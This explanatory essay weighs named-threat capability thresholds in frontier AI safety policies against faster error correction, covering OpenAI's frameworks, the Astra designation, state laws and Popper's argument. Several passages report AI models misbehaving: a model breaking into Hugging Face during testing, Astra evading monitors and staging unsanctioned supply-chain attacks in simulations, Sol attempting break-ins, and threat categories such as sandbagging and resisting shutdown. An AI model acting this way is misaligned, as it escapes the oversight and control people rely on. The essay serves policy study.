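# Should frontier AI safety policies name specific threats or fund faster error correction?

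## Capability thresholds, error correction and the choice between them

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Most list specific future harms, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, and set a level of model ability at which the developer must add protections. Critics who follow the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch doubt that anyone can draw up the right list, because the worst harms may depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. They would rather have developers and governments get faster at noticing and undoing mistakes. The disagreement affects decisions about staff, computing power and the wording of laws.

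### How the policies spread

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) finds the same two components in these policies. The company defines in advance the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous without extra protection, and it commits to a response if those conditions arise.

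When *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) came out in June 2024, only these three companies had policies of this kind. At a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies had promised to write one, and four more later joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published no policy.

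Legislators then began to require such policies. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. New York and Illinois have adopted similar requirements, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for comparable documents.

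These texts define "severe" differently, and a developer that sets a higher threshold has fewer threats to name. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that definition only partial credit because it doesn't specify how many thousands.

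### From a harm to a safeguard

A hypothetical case shows how a policy turns a feared harm into a rule. Suppose the harm a developer worries about is criminals seizing control of city water plants and demanding ransom. The developer then writes a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, what steps they would take, and which step AI makes easier. Here the criminals are a gang of competent programmers. They can already break into a plant's office network, but none of them understands the machinery that doses the water with chemicals, and a good enough model could supply that knowledge.

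The capability threshold follows from the missing step, so a model crosses the threshold if it can get from the office network to the dosing controls without expert help. In the evaluation, the developer builds a replica of a plant's network and gives a new model twenty tries. If the model succeeds more than once, the developer withholds it from the public until safeguards are in place, perhaps by giving access only to vetted security staff and guarding the model's files against theft. This promise to take a particular measure if a model reaches a particular ability is an if-then commitment.

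Existing policies take a similar approach. Google DeepMind identifies the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm through one of them. METR found that three threat models recur most often across the twelve policies it reviewed: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

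Developers could have tied their commitments to training compute or to an explicit limit on risk instead of to capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares these options. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly, because small models can turn out harmful and large ones benign. An explicit limit on risk, like the accident rates that aviation regulators set, would come closest to what people care about, but frontier AI has no comparable record of past failures from which to estimate the risk. Developers settled on capability thresholds as a compromise. The brief also supports setting them early, because protections against the gravest harms can take a long time to build.

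### Error correction and the time it takes

Error correction means finding out that a belief, a system or a policy is wrong, and changing it. A researcher who drops a refuted hypothesis is correcting an error, and so is a company that withdraws a faulty model. For a harmful event already under way, the useful measure is correction time, the time from its start to its containment. Correction time has four parts, which can differ greatly in length.

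In the earlier water plant example, an intruder starts changing the chemical dose at two in the morning, and staff regain control at half past ten.

| Part of correction time | At the plant | Length | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset to alert | A sensor alarm sounds at 5:00 | 3 hours | More sensors, or more sensitive ones |
| Alert to recognition | At 9:00 an engineer realizes that the sensor is working and somebody is inside the system | 4 hours | Fewer false alarms, better-trained staff |
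| Recognition to decision | At 10:00 the manager orders a switch to manual control | 1 hour | Authority to act without asking upward |
| Decision to containment | By 10:30 staff have cut the connection | 30 minutes | A tested shutdown switch |

The first two parts together make up detection latency, which here is seven hours out of eight and a half. Funding a faster switch could save at most half an hour, while funding a better alarm might save most of those seven hours. "Respond faster" is therefore too vague to serve as a budget line until somebody has measured how long each part takes.

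OpenAI has published figures for some of these parts. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, it described a new monitoring system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For the gravest alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the flag is false, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. This rule shortens correction time because staff don't have to confirm an attack before acting. On the last part, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

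These figures exclude the time before detection. The first 30 minutes begin when the monitoring system flags something, which may be well after the harmful activity started. Activity outside the system's coverage is not timed.

### The next engineer, the next unit of compute, the next clause

The debate is about where additional money and attention should go, given what developers and governments already do. Nobody in it proposes abolishing threat models or operating without alarms.

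A formula helps to make that concrete. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from one route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that each success does. Put invented numbers on the water plants. Before AI, criminals make 40 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50 million, for an expected loss of $40 million. With a capable model on the market, attempts rise to 100 and the success rate to 5%, and the expected loss becomes $250 million.

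The developer can now pay for either a safeguard against this threat or faster error correction. The safeguard might bring the success rate back down to 2%, while faster correction might leave the success rate alone but cut the damage per success from $50 million to $20 million. Either would bring the loss to $100 million, so on these numbers the cheaper option is better. In their main calculations for cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise attempts and success rates but hold the damage per success fixed. That simplification is reasonable for deciding where to set a threshold, but it leaves out the reduction in damage per success that faster correction would bring.

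One reason to break the tie in favor of speed is that the safeguard protects only against the threat its designers had in mind, while a plant that can quickly return to manual control is better prepared for any intruder, including one using a method nobody has listed. But speed helps only if the damage builds up over hours. If the altered water kills people in the first twenty minutes, an alarm after one hour is worth about the same as an alarm after three.

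The same choice comes up with each scarce resource. An engineer can spend the quarter building the replica plant for evaluations or cutting the false alarms that slow recognition. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). The company could have used that compute for research or more evaluations.

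*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals from November 2026, one leaning toward naming specific threats and the other toward faster error correction. An updated bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, adds AI that can train its own more powerful successors as a named category of catastrophic risk. California's new proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories, which would address correction time in any kind of emergency.

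Timing makes these decisions harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. SB 53 takes a middle course between acting early and waiting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and provides for reports of serious incidents, so that later rules can rest on better evidence.

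### Why each approach needs the other

Developers who rely on monitoring to catch errors must still decide what to look for. OpenAI's monitors check a model's activity against a broad list of named threats: unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. Developers must also decide which models to monitor, which requires a forecast of what each model can do. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that no monitoring was running on the model that broke out because the company had underestimated its abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concluded that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". But the immediate failure was a wrong estimate of a known kind of ability, which left the model without the monitoring that might have caught the mistake.

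Threat lists also depend on error correction, because a list of threats is a set of guesses and improves only if somebody finds the bad ones. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include provisions for revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026.

A single policy can also combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out tiers of capability for cyberattacks and weapons, along with a plan for detecting, investigating and containing incidents. It also varies its approach by type of harm. For the manipulation of public opinion, OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

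### Three things one might forecast

Much of the argument over whether AI is predictable runs together three different forecasts.

One can forecast progress on a known measure, such as how models will score on a given test next year, but the forecast doesn't identify which harm a higher score would bring. Anterola and colleagues use a measure of this sort for automated AI research. They establish a baseline trend in AI progress and check whether a new model departs from it. Even the trend is uncertain, as Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

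One can forecast when a named capability will arrive. In April 2025 OpenAI defined a "Critical" level of cyber ability, which a model reaches if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's model Astra had reached that level. The definition included no date and did not need one, since an if-then commitment takes effect whenever the tests detect the capability. Dates still matter because a safeguard that takes two years to build must be started two years before it is needed.

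Popper's argument concerns attempts to forecast the content of something nobody has yet thought of, such as a type of attack that rests on an undiscovered principle. A policy can allow for such a threat by describing the scale of its harm, as OpenAI does when its general definition of "Critical" covers new routes to severe harm "with no ready precedent". But the policy cannot describe the mechanism, so developers have no specific test to run or safeguard to prepare. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concedes that although developers can set thresholds for current and near-future models, they struggle to anticipate which protections will suit capabilities far beyond today's.

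Naming a biological attack with a known pathogen as a threat does not require predicting a new kind of harm, because people thought of such attacks long ago. The strength of the critics' argument against existing policies therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from harms already listed and how much from harms that nobody could list.

### The positions

Supporters of naming specific threats argue that some harms are too fast or too final to correct afterwards, so developers must prepare for them specifically and early. They favor anticipation, which means preventing predicted harms. Critical rationalists, who share Popper's view that knowledge grows by guesses and criticism, reply that unknown discoveries will shape the future, so a list of predicted harms gives false assurance and effort should go into finding and fixing errors. Another group would fund similar work for practical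 reasons. It favors resilience, the capacity to absorb harms and recover from them, because good detection and response help whether or not anyone predicted the harm. Others would set a general capability limit, which restricts models beyond some overall level of ability without specifying the harm expected. A last group would decide case by case, naming threats where damage is quick and irreversible and relying on correction where it is slow and repairable.

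## The case for naming threats in advance

The Frontier Model Forum wants thresholds set before development begins because many safeguards take too long to build if a developer waits for signs of trouble. OpenAI ran into this problem in the summer of 2026, when it tightened security in the environments where it trains and tests its strongest models. Engineers had to isolate workloads, restrict the workloads' internet access and remove shared services that an intruder might exploit. OpenAI reported great cost and delays, and weeks into the effort a significant number of projects still could not resume.

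A specific promise also lets other people check whether a developer has kept it. Almost any conduct would satisfy a promise to "respond appropriately to serious dangers". But if a company promises to withhold any model that reaches a water plant's dosing controls more than once in twenty tries, anyone with a replica plant and access to the model can test whether it complied. Precision matters most when keeping the promise is expensive, because a team that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find its test results reassuring. The Forum warns that safety decisions may become more ad hoc without thresholds set beforehand.

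Testers need to know what they are looking for, because nobody could design a detailed test for danger in general. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses biological weapons as its example. The company's evaluations cover five stages of making one, from the first idea to the release, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. The threat model also determines how hard testers push. A determined attacker would try to get around a model's refusals, so testers use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools.

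Finally, some harms can't be corrected after they happen. Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that this approach may not be possible for frontier AI, because a first accident could be global or irreversible.

That last argument applies to only some of the possible harms. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, rates biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw such a model and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse does. This reasoning seems more convincing for cybercrime, where attackers tend to start small, than for a contagious pathogen, where the first successful attack could be large. Supporters of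 naming threats therefore need a way to decide which harms to prepare for in advance.

### How a harm gets on the list

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four reasons for singling out a few extreme risks. The model must add something that existing tools, such as search engines, do not. The harm must be severe and large in scale. The path to that harm must be credible, though the harm need not be likely. And the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible once triggered, with too little warning for developers to react.

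Analysts look for such risks in two ways. They pick a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might contribute, or they take a model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. The policies of the Forum's members cover weapons and cyberattacks, which have historical precedents, and increasingly cover AI systems acting autonomously against human intentions. The Forum describes such behavior as "entirely novel", so the lists already contain at least one guess about a kind of event that nobody has seen. The Forum concedes that developers have limited evidence about how such harms would unfold and must avoid becoming too speculative.

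OpenAI's April 2025 framework has five tests of this kind, and OpenAI says Meta's policy partly informed them. A risk must pass all five before the company will track the capability behind it, measure that capability in each major release and prepare safeguards. The water plant attack shows how the tests work.

| Test | What OpenAI requires | The attack on water plants |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | Passes, because the model supplies the gang's missing knowledge |
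| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm | Passes, because the developer can build a replica plant |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Fails for one small town, but might pass for several large cities at once |
| Net new | Out of reach, at that scale or cost or for those attackers, with the tools of 2021 | Passes if the gang could not have learned the controls without AI |
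| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that follows at once, or that no feasible remedy can stop | Passes if the water poisons people within minutes, fails if the attack only closes a plant that staff can soon restart |

Under OpenAI's fifth test, severe harms pass if people would feel them as soon as the outcome occurs, or if they are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". A sudden harm therefore passes even if people can later repair the damage. The test excludes harms that are both slow and repairable, which are the ones that quick detection and response handle best. OpenAI's list is thus narrower than critics of threat lists sometimes assume. It also depends on the state of error correction, because a slow harm would no longer pass the test if society learned to stop it.

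### High, Critical and the waiting list

Three areas passed the tests in 2025, and OpenAI set two levels of capability for each. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open a new route.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one from start to finish without human intervention |
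| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

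For biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, High requires safeguards against misuse before release and protection against theft. High self-improvement requires only protection against theft. Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In April 2025 the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, and the framework's instruction for all three areas is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified controls that would meet a Critical standard. A supporter can defend this as a sensible default, since the work stops until somebody has an answer. But the missing controls also mean that naming a threat doesn't by itself secure the years of preparation described in the argument from lead time.

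Self-improvement is less clearly a named threat than the other two areas. OpenAI fears that a rapid acceleration of AI research would create new risks faster than its staff could identify them, with consequences it calls "hard-to-predict". The policy names the capability but not the resulting harm. A developer can therefore prepare for some unforeseen harms if it can identify the capability that would cause them.

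Below the tracked areas, OpenAI keeps five research categories for threats it considers less settled:

- long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction;
- sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests than in real use;
- autonomous replication, in which a model spreads, acquires resources and resists shutdown;
- undermining the safeguards placed on it;
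- nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better measurements for these threat categories, and it may promote them later. It held back the nuclear category because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons work outside classified settings, and the replication category because the threat models were still too immature. Naming the categories lets the company record a suspected threat before it can write a test for it.

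OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. The first version, from 2023, had a Critical level for models able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead leaves persuasion to OpenAI's rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not meet its criteria, but it did not say which of the five persuasion failed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society has a part to play but denies that this excuses OpenAI, and he favors restoring persuasion at least as a research category. His objection has force because mass manipulation might do its damage slowly and still be hard to reverse, for instance if it decided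 an election, and OpenAI's own wording covers slow harms that have no remedy.

### Astra, from warning to release

Cybersecurity was the first area in which an OpenAI model may have reached the Critical level, so it is a real example of what naming a threat achieves. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had crossed the threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from evaluations run over the preceding days. The company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of the model's files, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

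OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the company's practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. This puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, and it works only because the threshold has been stated.

OpenAI made the designation formal on September 1. *Path to Astra* reports that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer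 as soon as the browser opened a file.

The designation obliged OpenAI to guard against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself, during development and after release. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol. To test for unauthorized actions, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks alongside a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning.

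OpenAI's written policy called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28. *Path to Astra* lists protections and test results, but no general standard by which an outsider could judge them. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any model became Critical. In mid-August, when Astra was already under suspicion, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it.

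The threshold also doesn't fully explain the slowdown. OpenAI attributed the two-week pause at least partly to the break-in at Hugging Face by another of its models, an error it discovered after the fact. Naming the threat did give OpenAI a definition, a set of tests and a reason to act before Astra itself had harmed anyone. OpenAI could also build on cyber safeguards it had been strengthening since February, when it first deployed a model it treated as High. But it worked out much of the response to Critical in a few weeks, under pressure.

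Later evidence supports the designation. On December 1 the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

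The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test also bears more directly on one half of OpenAI's definition, planning and carrying out attacks on well-defended targets, than on the other, which requires finding unknown flaws in "many" real critical systems. Even so, an outside body could take a published threshold, build a demanding test and report whether the company's judgment held up. It would have had much less to test if the company had only promised to respond well to whatever threats arose.

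Checking whether the safeguards are good enough is harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. Later in September, the AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. This finding is in tension with OpenAI's description of Astra as its best-aligned model, although the two organizations tested different situations. The Critical threshold established that OpenAI needed strong safeguards against unauthorized actions, but not how strong they had to be.

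### The lists in law

Legislators have taken the same approach, with somewhat different lists. The European Union's code of practice names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Under California's SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets a minimum level of deaths or damage and arises in one of three ways: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

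New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with serious crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human intervention. Amendments that were agreed on when the governor signed the act brought it closer to California's law.

The laws also differ on harms that nobody has listed. Companies that sign the European code must assess the four named risks and also follow a process for identifying others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, so the code's list is a minimum. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no comparable requirement to look for other risks. California's definition covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material", which excludes the unforeseeable harms that worry the critics most.

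Who writes the list affects what it covers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, but a year later it published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet European and Californian requirements, and this again included harmful manipulation as a category (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not defined capability levels for it like those it uses for cyberattacks and weapons.

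### How precise the promises are

Vague thresholds weaken the case for named threats if that case rests partly on making promises that can be checked. The AI Lab Watch post points out that OpenAI's High level for biology could mean enabling one novice in ten thousand to create a weapon, or all of them. The High level for cybersecurity refers to automation, although a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it automates their work. The post also objects more broadly that safeguards need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that would fit any level of danger and doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

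The published wording is only part of how OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI also sets scores in advance that signal when a model may have reached one, and an internal group of senior staff then weighs those scores against other evidence. This makes decisions more consistent inside the company, but it doesn't help outsiders who cannot see the scores. The Astra case also shows that a company can apply a loose definition strictly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found large gains over Sol, with success on hard tasks rising from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any task in the most difficult group. A company looking for a reason to avoid the Critical label could have cited that result. OpenAI applied the label anyway, but another company, or OpenAI under more competitive pressure, might not.

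A related criticism is that the thresholds do not rest on any stated risk tolerance, meaning the probability and size of harm that a developer is prepared to accept. The formula from the water plant example shows why this matters. If T is the largest expected yearly loss that people will accept, the success rate of attacks must stay below

P = T / (N × h)

With 100 attempts a year, $50 million in damage per success and a tolerance (T) of $100 million, the limit on the success rate is 2%. A developer can then look for the test score that corresponds to a 2% real-world success rate. Without T, the only justification for a rule such as "more than one success in twenty tries" is that it sounds reasonable.

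The December 2025 evaluation of frameworks measured how common this gap is. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management group, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

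These scores measure whether a company has made a written commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. The scoring criteria also come from an earlier proposal led by one of SaferAI's own researchers. Still, a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Companies could therefore fix much of their governance by copying one another, but they all seem to find risk analysis difficult. That supports the Frontier Model Forum's reply that estimates for frontier AI are still mostly qualitative and rely on expert opinion.

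The Forum also identifies a difficulty that better estimates would not remove, which is choosing a baseline for comparison. A developer can compare its model with a fixed point in the past, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021, or with whatever else is on the market. A fixed baseline may penalize a careful company while its rivals press ahead, but a moving one allows "risk creep", in which each release adds little to the existing danger while the total keeps growing. OpenAI keeps the fixed baseline for its "net new" test, but it allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, find that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the rival.

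The lack of a stated tolerance for harm is a defect, but moving the money to error correction would not fix it, because someone deciding how quickly a water company must detect an intruder also needs to know how much harm is acceptable before detection.

### Harms outside the list

The objection closest to the critics' main concern is that a list of threats draws attention away from threats that are not on it. SaferAI's findings give this some support. Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on fixed categories and have no process for detecting new ones. Staff who test for biological and cyber capabilities may get very good at those tests and have little time for anything else.

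OpenAI's 2023 framework included a category for "unknown unknowns", which the 2025 version dropped. AI Lab Watch, otherwise a severe critic of the company, welcomed the change, arguing that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. This neglect is unsurprising, because without a threat model testers have nothing to measure and managers have no trigger for action.

The Forum describes a more workable approach. Some developers study how people use their models after release and consult experts in fields outside the current list. When they find something worrying, they can apply the four criteria for extreme risks to decide whether it belongs in the framework. On this view, the search for new threats adds to the list and needs its own staff and budget. The near-zero scores suggest that few companies have committed to providing them.

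Defenders can also point out that some safeguards protect against more than the threat that prompted them. A developer that secures a model's files for fear of cyberattacks also keeps thieves from using the model for any other purpose. OpenAI gives a similar reason for tracking cyber capabilities, which is that a model able to break out of its test environment or get past its monitors could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The benefit depends on the type of safeguard. Isolation and protection against theft limit what anyone can do with a model, including things nobody has thought of, but training a model to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens will do little against unrelated harms.

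## The argument that future discoveries cannot be predicted

Critical rationalists expect that hiring more people to look for harms missing from a developer's list would help less than it seems, because some of those harms depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. They take this argument from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. Popper was attacking historicism, of which Marxism was his main example. He used the term for the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict where humanity is heading.

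### Popper's five statements

Popper summed up the argument in the book's preface, which the machine learning researcher Vaden Masrani quotes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. In outline it runs:

1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how scientific knowledge will grow.
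3. Nobody, therefore, can predict the course of human history.
4. A theoretical science of history, comparable to theoretical physics, is therefore impossible.
5. Historicists are therefore pursuing an aim that they cannot achieve.

Few people would dispute that knowledge shapes history, and Popper thought that even those who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept this. The argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow. Popper found that claim convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

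The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Masrani also quotes, imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the predictor describes a rim, spokes and a hub. Nobody can invent the wheel after that, because the predictor has just done so. MacIntyre concluded that people cannot predict the invention of a radically new concept, since they would need the concept to state the prediction.

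Popper accepted that this short argument was not a proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, explains that he had worked out a proof separately but published it only in 1982, in *The Open Universe*. He aimed to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. He credited the technique to Alan Turing, who suggested it to him around 1950.

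As a simplified example, suppose a computer will finish a long calculation on Friday, but someone wants the answer on Monday. The only way to get the answer is to do the calculation. If the computer finishes on Tuesday, that is an early discovery rather than a prediction. People may still know a good deal about the answer in advance, such as that it will be a whole number.

Popper extended this result from single predictors to whole societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict what it will know in the future, so none can plan adequately for unexpected advances.

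Popper accepted that some predictions were possible. Scientists typically make conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can also predict unconditionally that an eclipse will occur, because they know that the conditions for it hold. But this works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", such as the solar system, and modern society has none of these properties. Economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. Popper denied only that anyone could predict historical developments to the extent that new knowledge affects them.

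### Deutsch on prophecy and precaution

Deutsch gave his own version in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker. He distinguishes a legitimate prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from a prophecy, which depends on knowledge nobody has yet created. A good explanation is one that is hard to change while still accounting for the facts. In 1900, for example, nobody could have included nuclear power in a forecast of energy production, because physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply energy. Even a forecaster who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming might have wrongly concluded that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because the forecaster would not have known about the later movement against nuclear energy.

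Deutsch accepts some predictions about matters that people can influence. He expects human activity to keep changing the atmosphere because the best explanations imply it and their rivals have failed under criticism, though such a prediction is still a guess that might be wrong. He is much less willing to accept probabilities that aren't based on an explanation. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit Earth, but Deutsch sees no basis for a figure covering objects from elsewhere in the galaxy. For the same reason, he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century.

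Deutsch's criticism of precaution responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing beads from an urn. White beads are beneficial technologies and black beads are technologies that destroy civilization, so people who keep drawing will eventually pick a black one unless they slow down and examine each bead. Deutsch replied that each white bead also reduces the number of black ones, because new knowledge provides new defenses, so slowing down would leave people more exposed. He added that many past civilizations perished because they lacked a little knowledge about hygiene or irrigation, and that none perished from creating too much science.

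That record is weak evidence about AI or engineered diseases, because earlier civilizations had no science powerful enough to destroy them. Deutsch rejects inferences from past cases to future ones, and he used the record mainly to argue that people who accept such inferences should want faster research. He bases his own case on the explanation that fundamental knowledge protects people against dangers they have not yet identified much better than knowledge aimed at a single problem does. If he is right, a developer that learns how models work in general gains more protection than one that learns how to block a particular misuse.

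Yet Deutsch doesn't oppose preparing for particular dangers. He told Walker that people are doing too little to counter artificially caused pandemics, and he wants them to develop defenses against asteroids before one is on its way. Biological attack is one of the threats that developers list most often. Deutsch disagrees with many supporters of those lists about slowing research and estimating probabilities, but he agrees that people should name threats and work on them.

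Deutsch recommends preserving the means of error correction. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he imagines a dialogue in which Socrates and the god Hermes consider the possibility that all morality follows from a duty not to destroy those means. The idea develops Popper's politics. Popper favored "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government pursues one specific goal at a time so that it can notice unintended effects and correct them. He also valued the freedom to criticize officials, because criticism is how a society finds out that a policy has failed.

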